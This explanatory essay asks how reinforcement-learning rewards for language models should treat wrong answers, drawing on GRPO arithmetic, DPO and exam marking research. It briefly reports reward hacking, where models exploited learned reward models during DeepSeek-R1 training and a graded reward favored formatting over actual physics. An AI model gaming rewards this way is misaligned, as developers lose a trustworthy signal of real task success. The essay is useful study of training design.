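# Should training signals rank one wrong answer above another?

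## How wrong answers differ and how training scores them

A large language model writes one fragment of text (a token) at a time, picking each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. Developers first train it to imitate existing text. Later, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rated responses more probable. The rating, or training signal, can be a number, which researchers call a reward, or a judgment that one response is better than another. For questions with a known answer, developers usually use a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so all wrong answers score the same.

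Take a question about the dose of a drug. The correct dose is 250 mg, and four responses come back:

- "255 mg"
- "2,500 mg"
- "2,500 mg, but I am only 30% sure"
- "I don't know"

All four answers score 0. A pharmacist would let the first one pass, reject the second, and probably appreciate the warning in the third. A graded reward, meaning one that takes more than two values, could reflect some of these differences, which are of several kinds.

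### Four differences that do not line up

Wrong answers differ most obviously in how far they are from the truth. If the correct dose is 250 mg, 255 mg is off by 5 mg and 2,500 mg is off by 2,250 mg, while "I don't know" gives no figure and so has no distance. Whether a wrong answer counts as a near-miss depends on how distance is measured. In milligrams, 25 mg is a much smaller error than 2,500 mg, but as a ratio, each is wrong by a factor of ten. Measured by characters changed, "250 g" is as close to "250 mg" as "255 mg" is, even though it is a thousandfold overdose.

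Then there is confidence, by which I mean how probable the model finds its own answer.

Suppose the same model is asked the question a hundred times and answers 255 mg sixty times and 2,500 mg thirty times. Its confidence is then about 60% in the near-miss and about 30% in the overdose. Confidence can also be measured by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but the figures came out too high because the model had usually reached an answer in its written reasoning by that point.

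Whether a response admits doubt is a separate matter, since a model can be unsure without saying so. The flat "2,500 mg" and the hedged version give the same figure with, in this example, the same 30% confidence, but only the hedged version tells the reader about the doubt. The probability a model writes beside its answer is its stated confidence. Answering "I don't know" without giving a figure is called abstention.

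Finally, wrong answers differ in how much harm they would cause if somebody acted on them. Answers further from the correct one are often more harmful, but how closely harm follows distance depends on the drug. A tenth of the right dose of a painkiller merely fails to work, while a tenth of the right dose of an antibiotic may be more dangerous in a severe infection.

| Response | Distance | Model's confidence | Doubt admitted | Harm if followed | Binary reward |
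|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 mg | 5 mg | 60% | no | negligible | 0 |
| 2,500 mg | 2,250 mg | 30% | no | possibly fatal | 0 |
| 2,500 mg, "only 30% sure" | 2,250 mg | 30% | yes | possibly fatal, but the reader has a reason to check | 0 |
| I don't know | none | none | yes | delay | 0 |

These columns rank the same responses differently. A reward based on closeness to the correct dose would rank 255 mg highest. A penalty proportional to confidence would penalize that same response most, because it is the error to which the model assigns the highest probability. A bonus for admitting doubt would rank the hedged overdose above the near-miss stated without hedging, even though the overdose would probably be worse for the patient.

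A model's stated confidence can also be accurate or inaccurate, separately from the answer itself. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single response of "30% sure" can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Damani and colleagues measure it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with more weight on larger bins. A model that is right 40% of the time and writes "40%" beside every answer scores perfectly on this measure, but its stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell its good answers from its bad ones.

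The line between right and wrong answers is itself a design choice. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four programs that check mathematical answers. One of them accepts any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference, so it rejects 251 for 250 but accepts 10,001 for 10,000. It would also reject 255 mg for 250 mg, a 2% error, but with a 3% tolerance it would give that answer full marks. Even a binary reward therefore depends on how close an answer is to the reference, through the tolerance its programmer chose. Rejecting correct answers is a more common error than accepting wrong ones, and two of the programs often rejected a correct expression because of stray whitespace or a full stop at the end.

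### From a score to a changed model

A reward changes a model through comparison. The most common method for questions with checkable answers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples a set of responses to one question, called a rollout group, and gives each a reward. It then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below a baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the group's own average:

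advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoRPO* that a positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The same advantage applies to every token in the response. Two further terms keep the updates small. One caps how much the training objective can improve from changing a response's probability, and the other penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

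If a fifth response to the dose question gives the correct "250 mg" and the other four are wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. The algorithm therefore penalizes the near-miss, the flat overdose, the hedged overdose and the abstention equally. If all five had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. A graded reward could give the four wrong responses different advantages, and any that scored above the group average would get a positive one.

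Dividing by the standard deviation favors questions on which the responses barely vary in correctness. In a group of sixteen with a single correct response, that response gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct response in a group where half are correct. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a trade-off, because dropping the division shrinks the signal from hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

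The formula does not require two-valued rewards. Garg and colleagues write that GRPO was originally proposed for binary rewards, but the version in *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model, a second neural network trained to rate responses. This version beat a simpler method that reinforced all correct responses equally and ignored the wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the improvement to varying the size of the rewards and penalties. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the simpler method also had no penalties.

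The other route skips numbers. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same question, one of them marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(better) ÷ π_ref(better) ] − β log[ π(worse) ÷ π_ref(worse) ] )

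Here π is the probability of a response under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference copy, β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest updates. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has equal weight.

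Both responses in a preference pair can be wrong. If the correct dose is 250 mg, an annotator can still mark 255 mg as better than 2,500 mg, and DPO can train on that pair just as it would on 250 mg against 255 mg. But a single pair records only which response was better, not by how much, so a trivial difference and a lethal one are recorded the same way.

### Why two values became the standard

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on checkable answers. Its reward was 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise, on about 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 instructions that a program could check were followed. The developers also tried adding scores from a learned reward model, but the results became noisier and they advised against it.

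*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then made the approach famous. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference and returned 1 or 0. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of tests checked the code. The company left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness was too hard to determine. Training with sixteen responses per question raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking during large-scale training, where models exploit the reward model to earn reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Learned reward models also need retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the process.

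The main arguments for two-valued scoring are still low cost and resistance to gaming. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) adds that a program returns the same score every time, so a developer can work out what the training is pushing toward. But Verma endorses two-valued scoring only when the task is truly pass or fail and the model already succeeds some of the time. Where a program can measure distance from the goal, Verma prefers a continuous reward, provided the measure is hard to exploit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) likewise calls binary correctness natural where exact checking is possible, but too coarse for a response that meets some requirements and misses others.

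Binary rewards are also attractive simply because they are hard to dispute. Two mathematicians will agree that 255 is wrong when the correct answer is 250, but they have no standard for deciding whether it deserves 0.9 or 0.5. A developer who picks a number has to defend it.

The checks are less reliable than commonly believed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of their errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average these checkers accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. In one study, for 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

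The two best-known recipes weren't strictly binary either. *Tulu 3* took 10 points off any response that hit the length limit before finishing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned a separate reward, weighted equally with correctness, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the prescribed tags. Two wrong answers could therefore already score differently if one was cut off or didn't use the tags correctly.

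### What exactly is in question

How much reward a wrong answer should get depends on the scale. Under GRPO, only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 10 and 0 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, or 1 and −1. We can set a correct answer at 1 and the flat, confident overdose at 0. The designer of a training signal then has to decide where 255 mg, the hedged 2,500 mg and "I don't know" belong on that scale. One option is to leave all three at 0. Otherwise, the designer must specify which of the four differences moves a response off 0, how far it moves, and what happens when two differences pull in opposite directions.

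## Marks for partial knowledge in examinations

Long before language models existed, examiners had to decide how to mark near-misses, doubtful answers and blanks. On a five-option question, a student who knows nothing has a one in five chance of full marks. A student who has narrowed the options to two still has an even chance of getting zero, the same mark as a student who guessed blindly and got it wrong. Some test designers responded by deducting marks for errors, and others gave marks for expressing uncertainty. A few statisticians kept the test unchanged and looked at which wrong option each student had picked.

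### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and an error loses L marks. L is the error penalty, meaning the amount a wrong answer loses relative to an abstention, which in an examination is a blank. For a student whose probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which beats a blank whenever

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty the threshold is 0, and the student should answer everything. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. An examiner who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty L to t ÷ (1 − t).

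The examiner can set the same threshold without taking marks away, by giving 1 for a right answer, t for a blank and 0 for an error. The student then compares p with t directly. Adding L to every mark in the first scheme and dividing by 1 + L gives these marks.

The usual penalty in examinations is small. Formula scoring deducts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for an error on a question with k options, or a quarter of a mark when there are five. The threshold for answering is then 1/k, or 20% with five options, which is the chance that a blind guess is correct. Such a guess earns 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average, the same as a blank. But a student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly among the rest, and gains 1/16 of a mark on average by doing so. Ruling out two options raises the gain to 1/6, and ruling out three raises it to 3/8.

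Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that under these formulas, answering is never worse than omitting for a student who wants the highest expected score. A student's probabilities for the five options add up to 100%, so the favorite must have at least 20%, which is enough that answering doesn't lower the expected score. But the instructions for formula scoring tend to discourage guessing, and a student who follows them can lose marks.

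All this depends on the question listing options. If it asks for the dose of a drug without listing any, a student's best guess may have a 5% chance of being right, and a penalty of a quarter of a mark is then enough to make leaving the answer blank the better choice. Most questions people ask language models are open-ended like this.

### Crossing out options

In 1956 Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed that students cross out every option they believe to be wrong, instead of picking the one they believe to be right. A student who is sure of the answer crosses out all the other options, while one who is torn between two leaves both unmarked. If a perfect response to a five-option question earns 1 point, a student earns 1/4 point for each wrong option crossed out and loses 1 point for crossing out the right one.

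Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried a later variant by Arnold and Arnold, in which every response that crosses out the right answer loses the same amount. With five options, the two rules give these marks:

| Options left standing | Right answer among them: original rule | Right answer among them: adapted rule | Right answer crossed out: original rule | Right answer crossed out: adapted rule |
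|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −3/4 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | −1 | −1/4 |
| 5 (blank) | 0 | 0 | | |

Under the original rule, each crossing-out is a separate bet that gains 1/4 or loses 1. The loss is four times the gain, so by the threshold rule, crossing out an option raises the expected score when the student is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. Suppose a student gives 250 mg a 50% chance of being the right dose, 255 mg 30%, 25 mg 10%, and 2,500 mg and 250 g 5% each. The best response is to show the doubt between 250 mg and 255 mg by leaving both standing and crossing out the other three, which scores 0.5 on average. Crossing out 255 mg as well lowers the average to 0.375.

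The original rule also ranks wrong responses, though in an odd order. If the right dose is 250 mg, a student who crosses out every dose except 25 mg loses 1/4 of a mark, while one who crosses out only 250 mg loses a full mark. This order is defensible as a measure of knowledge, because the first student correctly rejected three wrong doses and the second rejected none. But it is a poor way to teach students to admit doubt, because the student who committed to one wrong dose scores higher than the one who left four open.

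The adapted rule removes that ranking. It also cuts the marks for partial knowledge to x/((n − x)(n − 1)), where n is the number of options and x the number of wrong ones the student crossed out. These are the same 1/16, 1/6 and 3/8 that a student would average by guessing among the remaining options under formula scoring. Vanderoost and colleagues argue that this reduces the need to guess, because students who report their doubt honestly already get the average mark for guessing.

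They acknowledge that this holds only if the student is equally torn between the remaining options. With five options, the average mark under the adapted rule is 5/4 times the average probability of the remaining options, minus 1/4. That average probability is highest when only the favorite remains, so naming the favorite always earns at least as many marks on average as showing doubt. For the student above, keeping both 250 mg and 255 mg earns 0.25 on average, against 0.375 for 250 mg alone. The adapted rule lets the student accept a lower average mark in order to gamble less.

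In the 2015–16 academic year, 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium sat one exam under the adapted rule and another under formula scoring. Depending on the exam, they showed doubt on 15 to 19% of questions under the adapted rule, usually between two options, and the share of questions left blank was about 5 percentage points lower than under formula scoring. Exam scores did not differ significantly between the rules once the researchers allowed for grade average, gender and exam date. Students preferred the adapted rule and reported less stress under it, but only about a quarter of them filled in the questionnaire. Within each course, the two year groups used different rules, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from differences between the groups. The researchers rely on seeing the same pattern in a second course, where the groups swapped rules.

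*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond et al., 2013) had already reported results for the original rule from a voluntary practice test with 176 undergraduates. Students scored higher, were more satisfied and felt less anxious than when they had to choose a single answer and lost marks if it was wrong. But the scores were higher partly because the rule is more generous to students who are in doubt, so an examiner who switches to it would have to set harder questions or raise the pass mark.

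### Marks for certainty

Crossing out options records a student's doubt only in discrete steps. In 1965 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti instead represented a student's knowledge of a question as a probability for each option. He asked which response a given scoring method makes best for each possible set of probabilities. Students could respond by ranking the options, dividing points among them, or stating the probabilities themselves, which requires separate scoring rules. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004), a paper on teaching with degrees of certainty, quotes his claim: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible."

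In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, sets out a simple scheme in which the student answers in the ordinary way and then ticks one of three certainty levels. The last three columns of the table below show the average mark for students with different chances of being right.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average at 60% | Average at 70% | Average at 90% |
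|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The switching points follow from the threshold rule. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark to a right answer and takes 2 off a wrong one, so it raises the expected mark when the chance of being right is above 2/3, or 67%. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another mark to a right answer and takes another 4 off a wrong one, so that chance must be above 4/5, or 80%.

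The lowest level has no penalty, so a student who is 30% sure still writes down an answer and marks it as doubtful. The examiner then sees both the answer and the doubt, whereas if the student had left a blank under formula scoring, the examiner would not have seen the answer. Overconfidence lowers a student's mark. A student who is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 of a mark per question by always picking level 3, but gains 0.6 by always picking level 1.

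This scheme ranks wrong answers by certainty alone. A confident answer of 255 mg loses 6 marks, while a doubtful answer of 2,500 mg loses none. Some medical examinations have addressed this problem by penalizing dangerous answers separately. The scheme also doesn't distinguish a wild guess from a fairly good one, since a student who is 5% sure and one who is 60% sure both do best by choosing level 1.

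Gardner-Medwin also argues that students gain from having to justify their confidence or reservations, and that the exam data become more reliable and valid.

### What the choice of wrong option gives away

Another way to tell wrong answers apart needs no new instructions. In item response theory, statisticians model the probability of each response to a question as a function of the student's ability, usually written θ. The simplest versions record only right or wrong. In 1972 R. Darrell Bock proposed a version, the nominal response model, that keeps every option separate:

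P(option j) = exp(a_j θ + c_j) ÷ Σ_h exp(a_h θ + c_h)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to 1. c_j captures how popular option j is in general, and a_j captures how its popularity changes with ability. The statistician estimates both from the answers of many students, then uses them to estimate each student's ability.

Suppose the estimated value of a is 0.2 for 255 mg and −1.2 for 2,500 mg, and c is the same for both. The probability of picking 255 mg divided by the probability of picking 2,500 mg is then exp(1.4θ). A student of above-average ability, at θ = 1, is about four times as likely to pick 255 mg as 2,500 mg, and the reverse holds for a student at θ = −1. Both answers are wrong, but they shift the estimate of the student's ability in different directions.

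Bock tried the model on twenty vocabulary questions. Taking into account which wrong options students chose made the ability estimates substantially more precise for students below the median and made little difference above it, as one would expect, since stronger students make fewer errors.

The ranking of wrong answers here comes from the data, so no examiner has to decide whether 255 mg is "close". But the ranking reflects who makes an error, which isn't quite the same as how bad the error is. If mostly strong students fall for a subtle trap, the model will count that error as a sign of ability, however far the answer is from the correct one.

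Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 suits questions that students solve in steps. His example was to calculate √(7.5/0.3 − 16). Dividing correctly gives 25 and earns one mark, subtracting gives 9 and earns a second, and the root, 3, earns a third. For a question with a maximum of m marks, the model is

P(score x) = exp[(θ − δ_1) + … + (θ − δ_x)] ÷ Σ_h exp[(θ − δ_1) + … + (θ − δ_h)]

where h runs from 0 to m and the bracket is zero for a score of 0. Each δ is the difficulty of one step, more exactly the ability at which a student is as likely to score x as x − 1. With two steps of difficulty −1 and 1, a student at θ = 0 has a 21% chance of no marks, a 58% chance of one and a 21% chance of two. At θ = 1, the chances are 6%, 47% and 47%.

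Unlike Bock, Masters takes the order of the scores as given. The examiner decides that reaching 9 is better than stopping at 25, and the data are used only to estimate how hard each step is. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* later derived the partial credit model for tests in which students cross out options.

### Whether the extra marks measure students better

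A test is reliable if another set of similar questions would rank the same students in much the same way. It is valid if the ranking reflects what the examiner wanted to know. Giving marks for partial knowledge ought to improve both, since a mark that separates two students who both got a question wrong contains more information than one that doesn't.

*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven methods on six criteria, using different groups of students and tests in four subject areas. No method was consistently better than the others, and the best one depended on the subject. Students used the new ways to respond surprisingly often, so lack of use does not explain the disappointing results.

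The study also found that stronger students were, on average, better judges of how much they knew, and so could benefit more from the special marks. Such methods therefore reward self-judgment as well as uncovering knowledge that right-or-wrong marking misses. If two students know equally much about pharmacology, the one who better judges what they know will get the higher mark. An examiner who wants to measure only knowledge of pharmacology should count that difference as contamination.

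Powers and Brennan (2009), in *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams*, analyzed the answers of 20,000 biology students and 20,000 world history students on exams that American schoolchildren take for college credit. The exams used formula scoring, so each wrong answer on the five-option questions lost a student a quarter of a mark. When the researchers marked the same answers without this penalty, the multiple-choice section became slightly more reliable, but the combined score, which included written answers, became slightly less so. They trace the drop to a lower covariance between the two sections. That may be partly because multiple-choice marks vary less without a penalty, which gives the less reliable written answers more influence on the total.

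They warn against judging the penalty by either result. Caution makes sense because the students sat the exam expecting to lose marks for errors. Without a penalty they would presumably have filled in many of their blanks, and nobody can recover those guesses by re-marking the old papers.

### What caution costs

The threshold rule applies to students who care only about their average mark. Real students may also dislike losing marks, and so leave a question blank when guessing would raise their mark on average. With five options and formula scoring, a student who leaves ten questions blank loses 3.75 marks on average if they could have narrowed each to two options, but only about 0.6 if they could have ruled out just one option in each. Overly cautious students therefore lose more marks per blank when they know more about the questions they skip.

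Much of the research on this concerns differences between men and women. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied what happened when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance examination. Women had skipped considerably more questions than men, and that gap shrank. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. The result for high performers fits the arithmetic above. However, Vanderoost and colleagues cite work by Espinosa and Gardeazabal in which the penalty mostly hurt cautious students with little knowledge. The two findings may be compatible if weaker students leave so many more blanks that the small loss on each one adds up.

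Rewarding blanks has a similar effect to penalizing errors. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play it safe girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which half the questions gave a mark for a blank and the other half scored blanks and errors the same. Everyone answered both kinds, so the researchers could compare how each participant responded to the two scoring rules. Female participants left significantly more blanks than male participants when blanks earned a mark.

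A general female aversion to risk doesn't explain all of this. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that in Turkish college admission tests, women in the quantitative track skipped significantly more questions than men, while there was no significant difference in the other tracks. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general aversion to risk would be unlikely to reverse with the subject, so confidence in the particular subject seems a better explanation.

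The wording of a scoring rule can also matter, even when the arithmetic is the same. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which participants said how certain they would need to be before answering a question. Their willingness to guess depended on whether they saw the scoring as gains or losses.

### Measuring a student and changing one

Until 2016 the SAT, the best-known American college entrance test, deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer on five-option questions. College Board (2014), the organization that runs it, announced that the redesigned test would count only right answers, which it called a "simpler, more transparent model". Adams (2014) reports in *College Board Unveils ‘Draft’ Materials for New SAT* that the organization also wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and have students give their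 best answer to every question without fear of losing marks. At the same time, the College Board cut the number of options from five to four because the fifth had added little to the measurement.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel had recommended counting only right answers two decades earlier, because this discourages blanks and still works when students have different aims or misjudge their own uncertainty. These are good reasons when the purpose of the mark is to compare students. Under this rule, every student's best strategy is to answer every question, so the score no longer depends on who is willing to guess. Lucky guesses add noise, but adding more questions reduces it. Guessing also does no harm, because nobody acts on a student's exam answers.

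Unlike an examination, a training signal is meant to change what the model does next, so the behavior that a marking rule encourages is what training produces. Counting only right answers encourages the model to guess on every question, and a model that has learned to guess will keep guessing when a patient asks about a dose. The case for dropping the penalty for wrong answers in examinations therefore doesn't apply to training.

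The evidence on nervous students doesn't carry over to models trained with GRPO, which tends to make the kind of response with the higher average reward more likely, even if its rewards vary widely. Under the adapted rule for crossing out options, the Leuven students honestly showed their doubt, although naming a favorite would have brought them at least as many marks on average. A model trained on the same marks would probably learn to name its favorite and stop showing doubt. The original rule would do more to prevent this, because it gives a higher average mark for leaving two options standing whenever each has more than a 20% chance of being right.

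Ben-Simon and colleagues found that marks for partial knowledge favor students who can judge what they know. In an exam, this interferes with measuring knowledge of the subject. The same effect could be useful in training, because developers would like models to learn to judge their own knowledge.

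## When a difference between wrong answers reaches the model

In GRPO, a reward affects the model only through the advantage, which also depends on the other responses in the rollout group. Even if a designer carefully scores four wrong doses differently, the comparison with the group may erase those differences or give a low-scoring dose a positive advantage. The result depends largely on how many different rewards the group contains.

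### Groups in which every response scores the same

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, that reward is also the group's mean, and every advantage is zero. Under a binary reward, this happens when the responses are all right or all wrong. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probabilities. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G responses is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G and all right with probability p^G. At p = 20%, a group of four is all wrong 41% of the time, a group of eight 17% and a group of sixteen 3%. On a harder question, with p = 5%, even a group of sixteen is all wrong 44% of the time.

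Such groups are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with sixteen responses per problem. Nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a smaller model and eight responses per problem, and 57% of their groups were either all right or all wrong.

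The share of groups without a signal can grow as a model improves. In a simulated training run, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that this share rose toward 100%, because the simulated model came to answer most questions correctly every time. Such all-right groups are harmless because they contain no errors to correct. All-wrong groups are a problem because the developer has paid for the responses, yet the model learns nothing from a question it can't yet answer.

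How much this lowers accuracy is less clear. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that a higher share of all-wrong questions correlated with lower relative performance (−0.86). But a weaker model fails more questions anyway, so some correlation would appear even if the wasted groups did not lower performance.

Feng and colleagues got a training signal from groups of answers that were all wrong by penalizing an error more when the model had assigned it a higher probability. Other developers give partial credit.

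### Two scores and a vanishing penalty

Now suppose a group contains exactly two different rewards, and a fraction f of the responses earn the higher one. Then:

mean = f × high + (1 − f) × low

standard deviation = (high − low) × √(f(1 − f))

The higher reward lies (1 − f)(high − low) above the mean, and the lower one lies f(high − low) below it. Both distances contain the gap between the rewards, and so does the standard deviation, so the gap cancels when GRPO divides one by the other:

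advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − f) ÷ f)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(f ÷ (1 − f))

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive this result, and Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the same formula in terms of the numbers of right and wrong responses. The advantages depend on how many responses earned each reward, and the size of the gap has no effect. With one right response and three wrong ones, f is 1/4:

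| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −9 | −6.5 | 4.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

An error penalty of 9 raises an exam candidate's threshold for answering from 0 to 90%, but it changes nothing in this rollout group.

Abstentions add a third reward, but the size of the penalty still has no effect on the advantages unless a single group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If three responses give an overdose and the fourth is "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. If three responses are right and the fourth abstains, the abstention gets −1.73, again whatever the penalty. The model still learns that abstaining is better than being wrong and worse than being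 right. But it can't learn from these groups how sure it should be before answering, even though the penalty was chosen to set that threshold.

He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, which they say is why an earlier attempt to teach one model to follow different confidence targets failed. Even in these groups, raising the penalty for errors mainly raises the advantage of abstaining. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and two errors, a penalty of 1 gives the right answer an advantage of 1.51, the abstention 0.30 and each error −0.90. A penalty of 9 gives 1.10, 0.89 and −1.00. The larger penalty discourages the errors only slightly more, but the update now encourages the abstention almost as strongly as the right answer.

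The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. In the group of one right and three wrong responses, a penalty of 9 then gives advantages of 7.5 and −2.5, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 with no penalty. But questions with large penalties can then dominate training. He and colleagues also cite two studies that defend the division, one because it can make training more stable and the other because it lets the model learn from fewer samples. In the simulated run, the division gave modest extra weight to questions with nearly uniform results. Questions that the model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time made up 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it.

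### The same arithmetic can produce overconfidence

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a less obvious effect of the division. They trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% responses score 0.25 higher. If it doesn't, they score 1.10 lower. On average they score about 0.15 lower (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10). But each group contains only two distinct rewards, in equal numbers, so after the division the advantages are always 1 and −1. The 90% responses then have the higher average advantage, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because the division discards how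 much more a confident forecast loses when wrong than it gains when right.

Bereket and Leskovec analyze groups with a wider spread of predictions. Once most predictions are above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the standard deviation is larger in those groups. Dividing by it weakens the penalty for overconfidence, so the model becomes more confident, which weakens the penalty further.

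In the first experiment, a minimal model predicted the answers to 10,000 artificial questions in twenty categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO pushed the predictions to 1% for categories with a true rate below one half and to 99% for the rest. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In a later experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open language model, was trained to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

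Two other common training methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation also produced well-calibrated models, so the division is probably the cause of the bias. The bias may be different on ordinary questions. In these experiments, every response in a group was scored against the same outcome, but a group of answers to a dose question can contain both right and wrong ones. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, but did not train a model with it.

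### When the least bad failure wins

When there are three or more different rewards, the division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose one response gives the correct dose, one gives 255 mg and two give 2,500 mg. If the near-miss earns half credit and the overdoses earn nothing, the advantages are 1.51 for the correct dose, 0.30 for the near-miss and −0.90 for each overdose, so training makes the near-miss more likely. If the near-miss earns only 0.1, its advantage is −0.42, against −0.65 for each overdose, so training discourages it, but less strongly than the overdoses.

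The correct dose may also be missing from the group. If one response gives 255 mg and three give 2,500 mg, there are again only two rewards, and the near-miss gets an advantage of 1.73 however small its partial credit, the same as the correct dose would have received in its place. Among three correct responses, the near-miss would get −1.73, even with a reward of 0.9.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in a system that recommends items. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group contained an item that anyone had named, that list received the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. In one run with this reward, the model's measured drift from its reference copy rose from 0.6 to 47, and training broke down. A run with another model and a control on length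 went well, so the breakdown was a worst case.

A graded reward may also add distinctions that have little to do with the subject. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared a binary reward with a graded reward with five components on olympiad physics problems. The graded reward changed the order of 14.3% of response pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong responses. The changes favored responses with the expected formula formatting, which a model can produce without solving the physics. *Physics-R1* recommends the binary reward.

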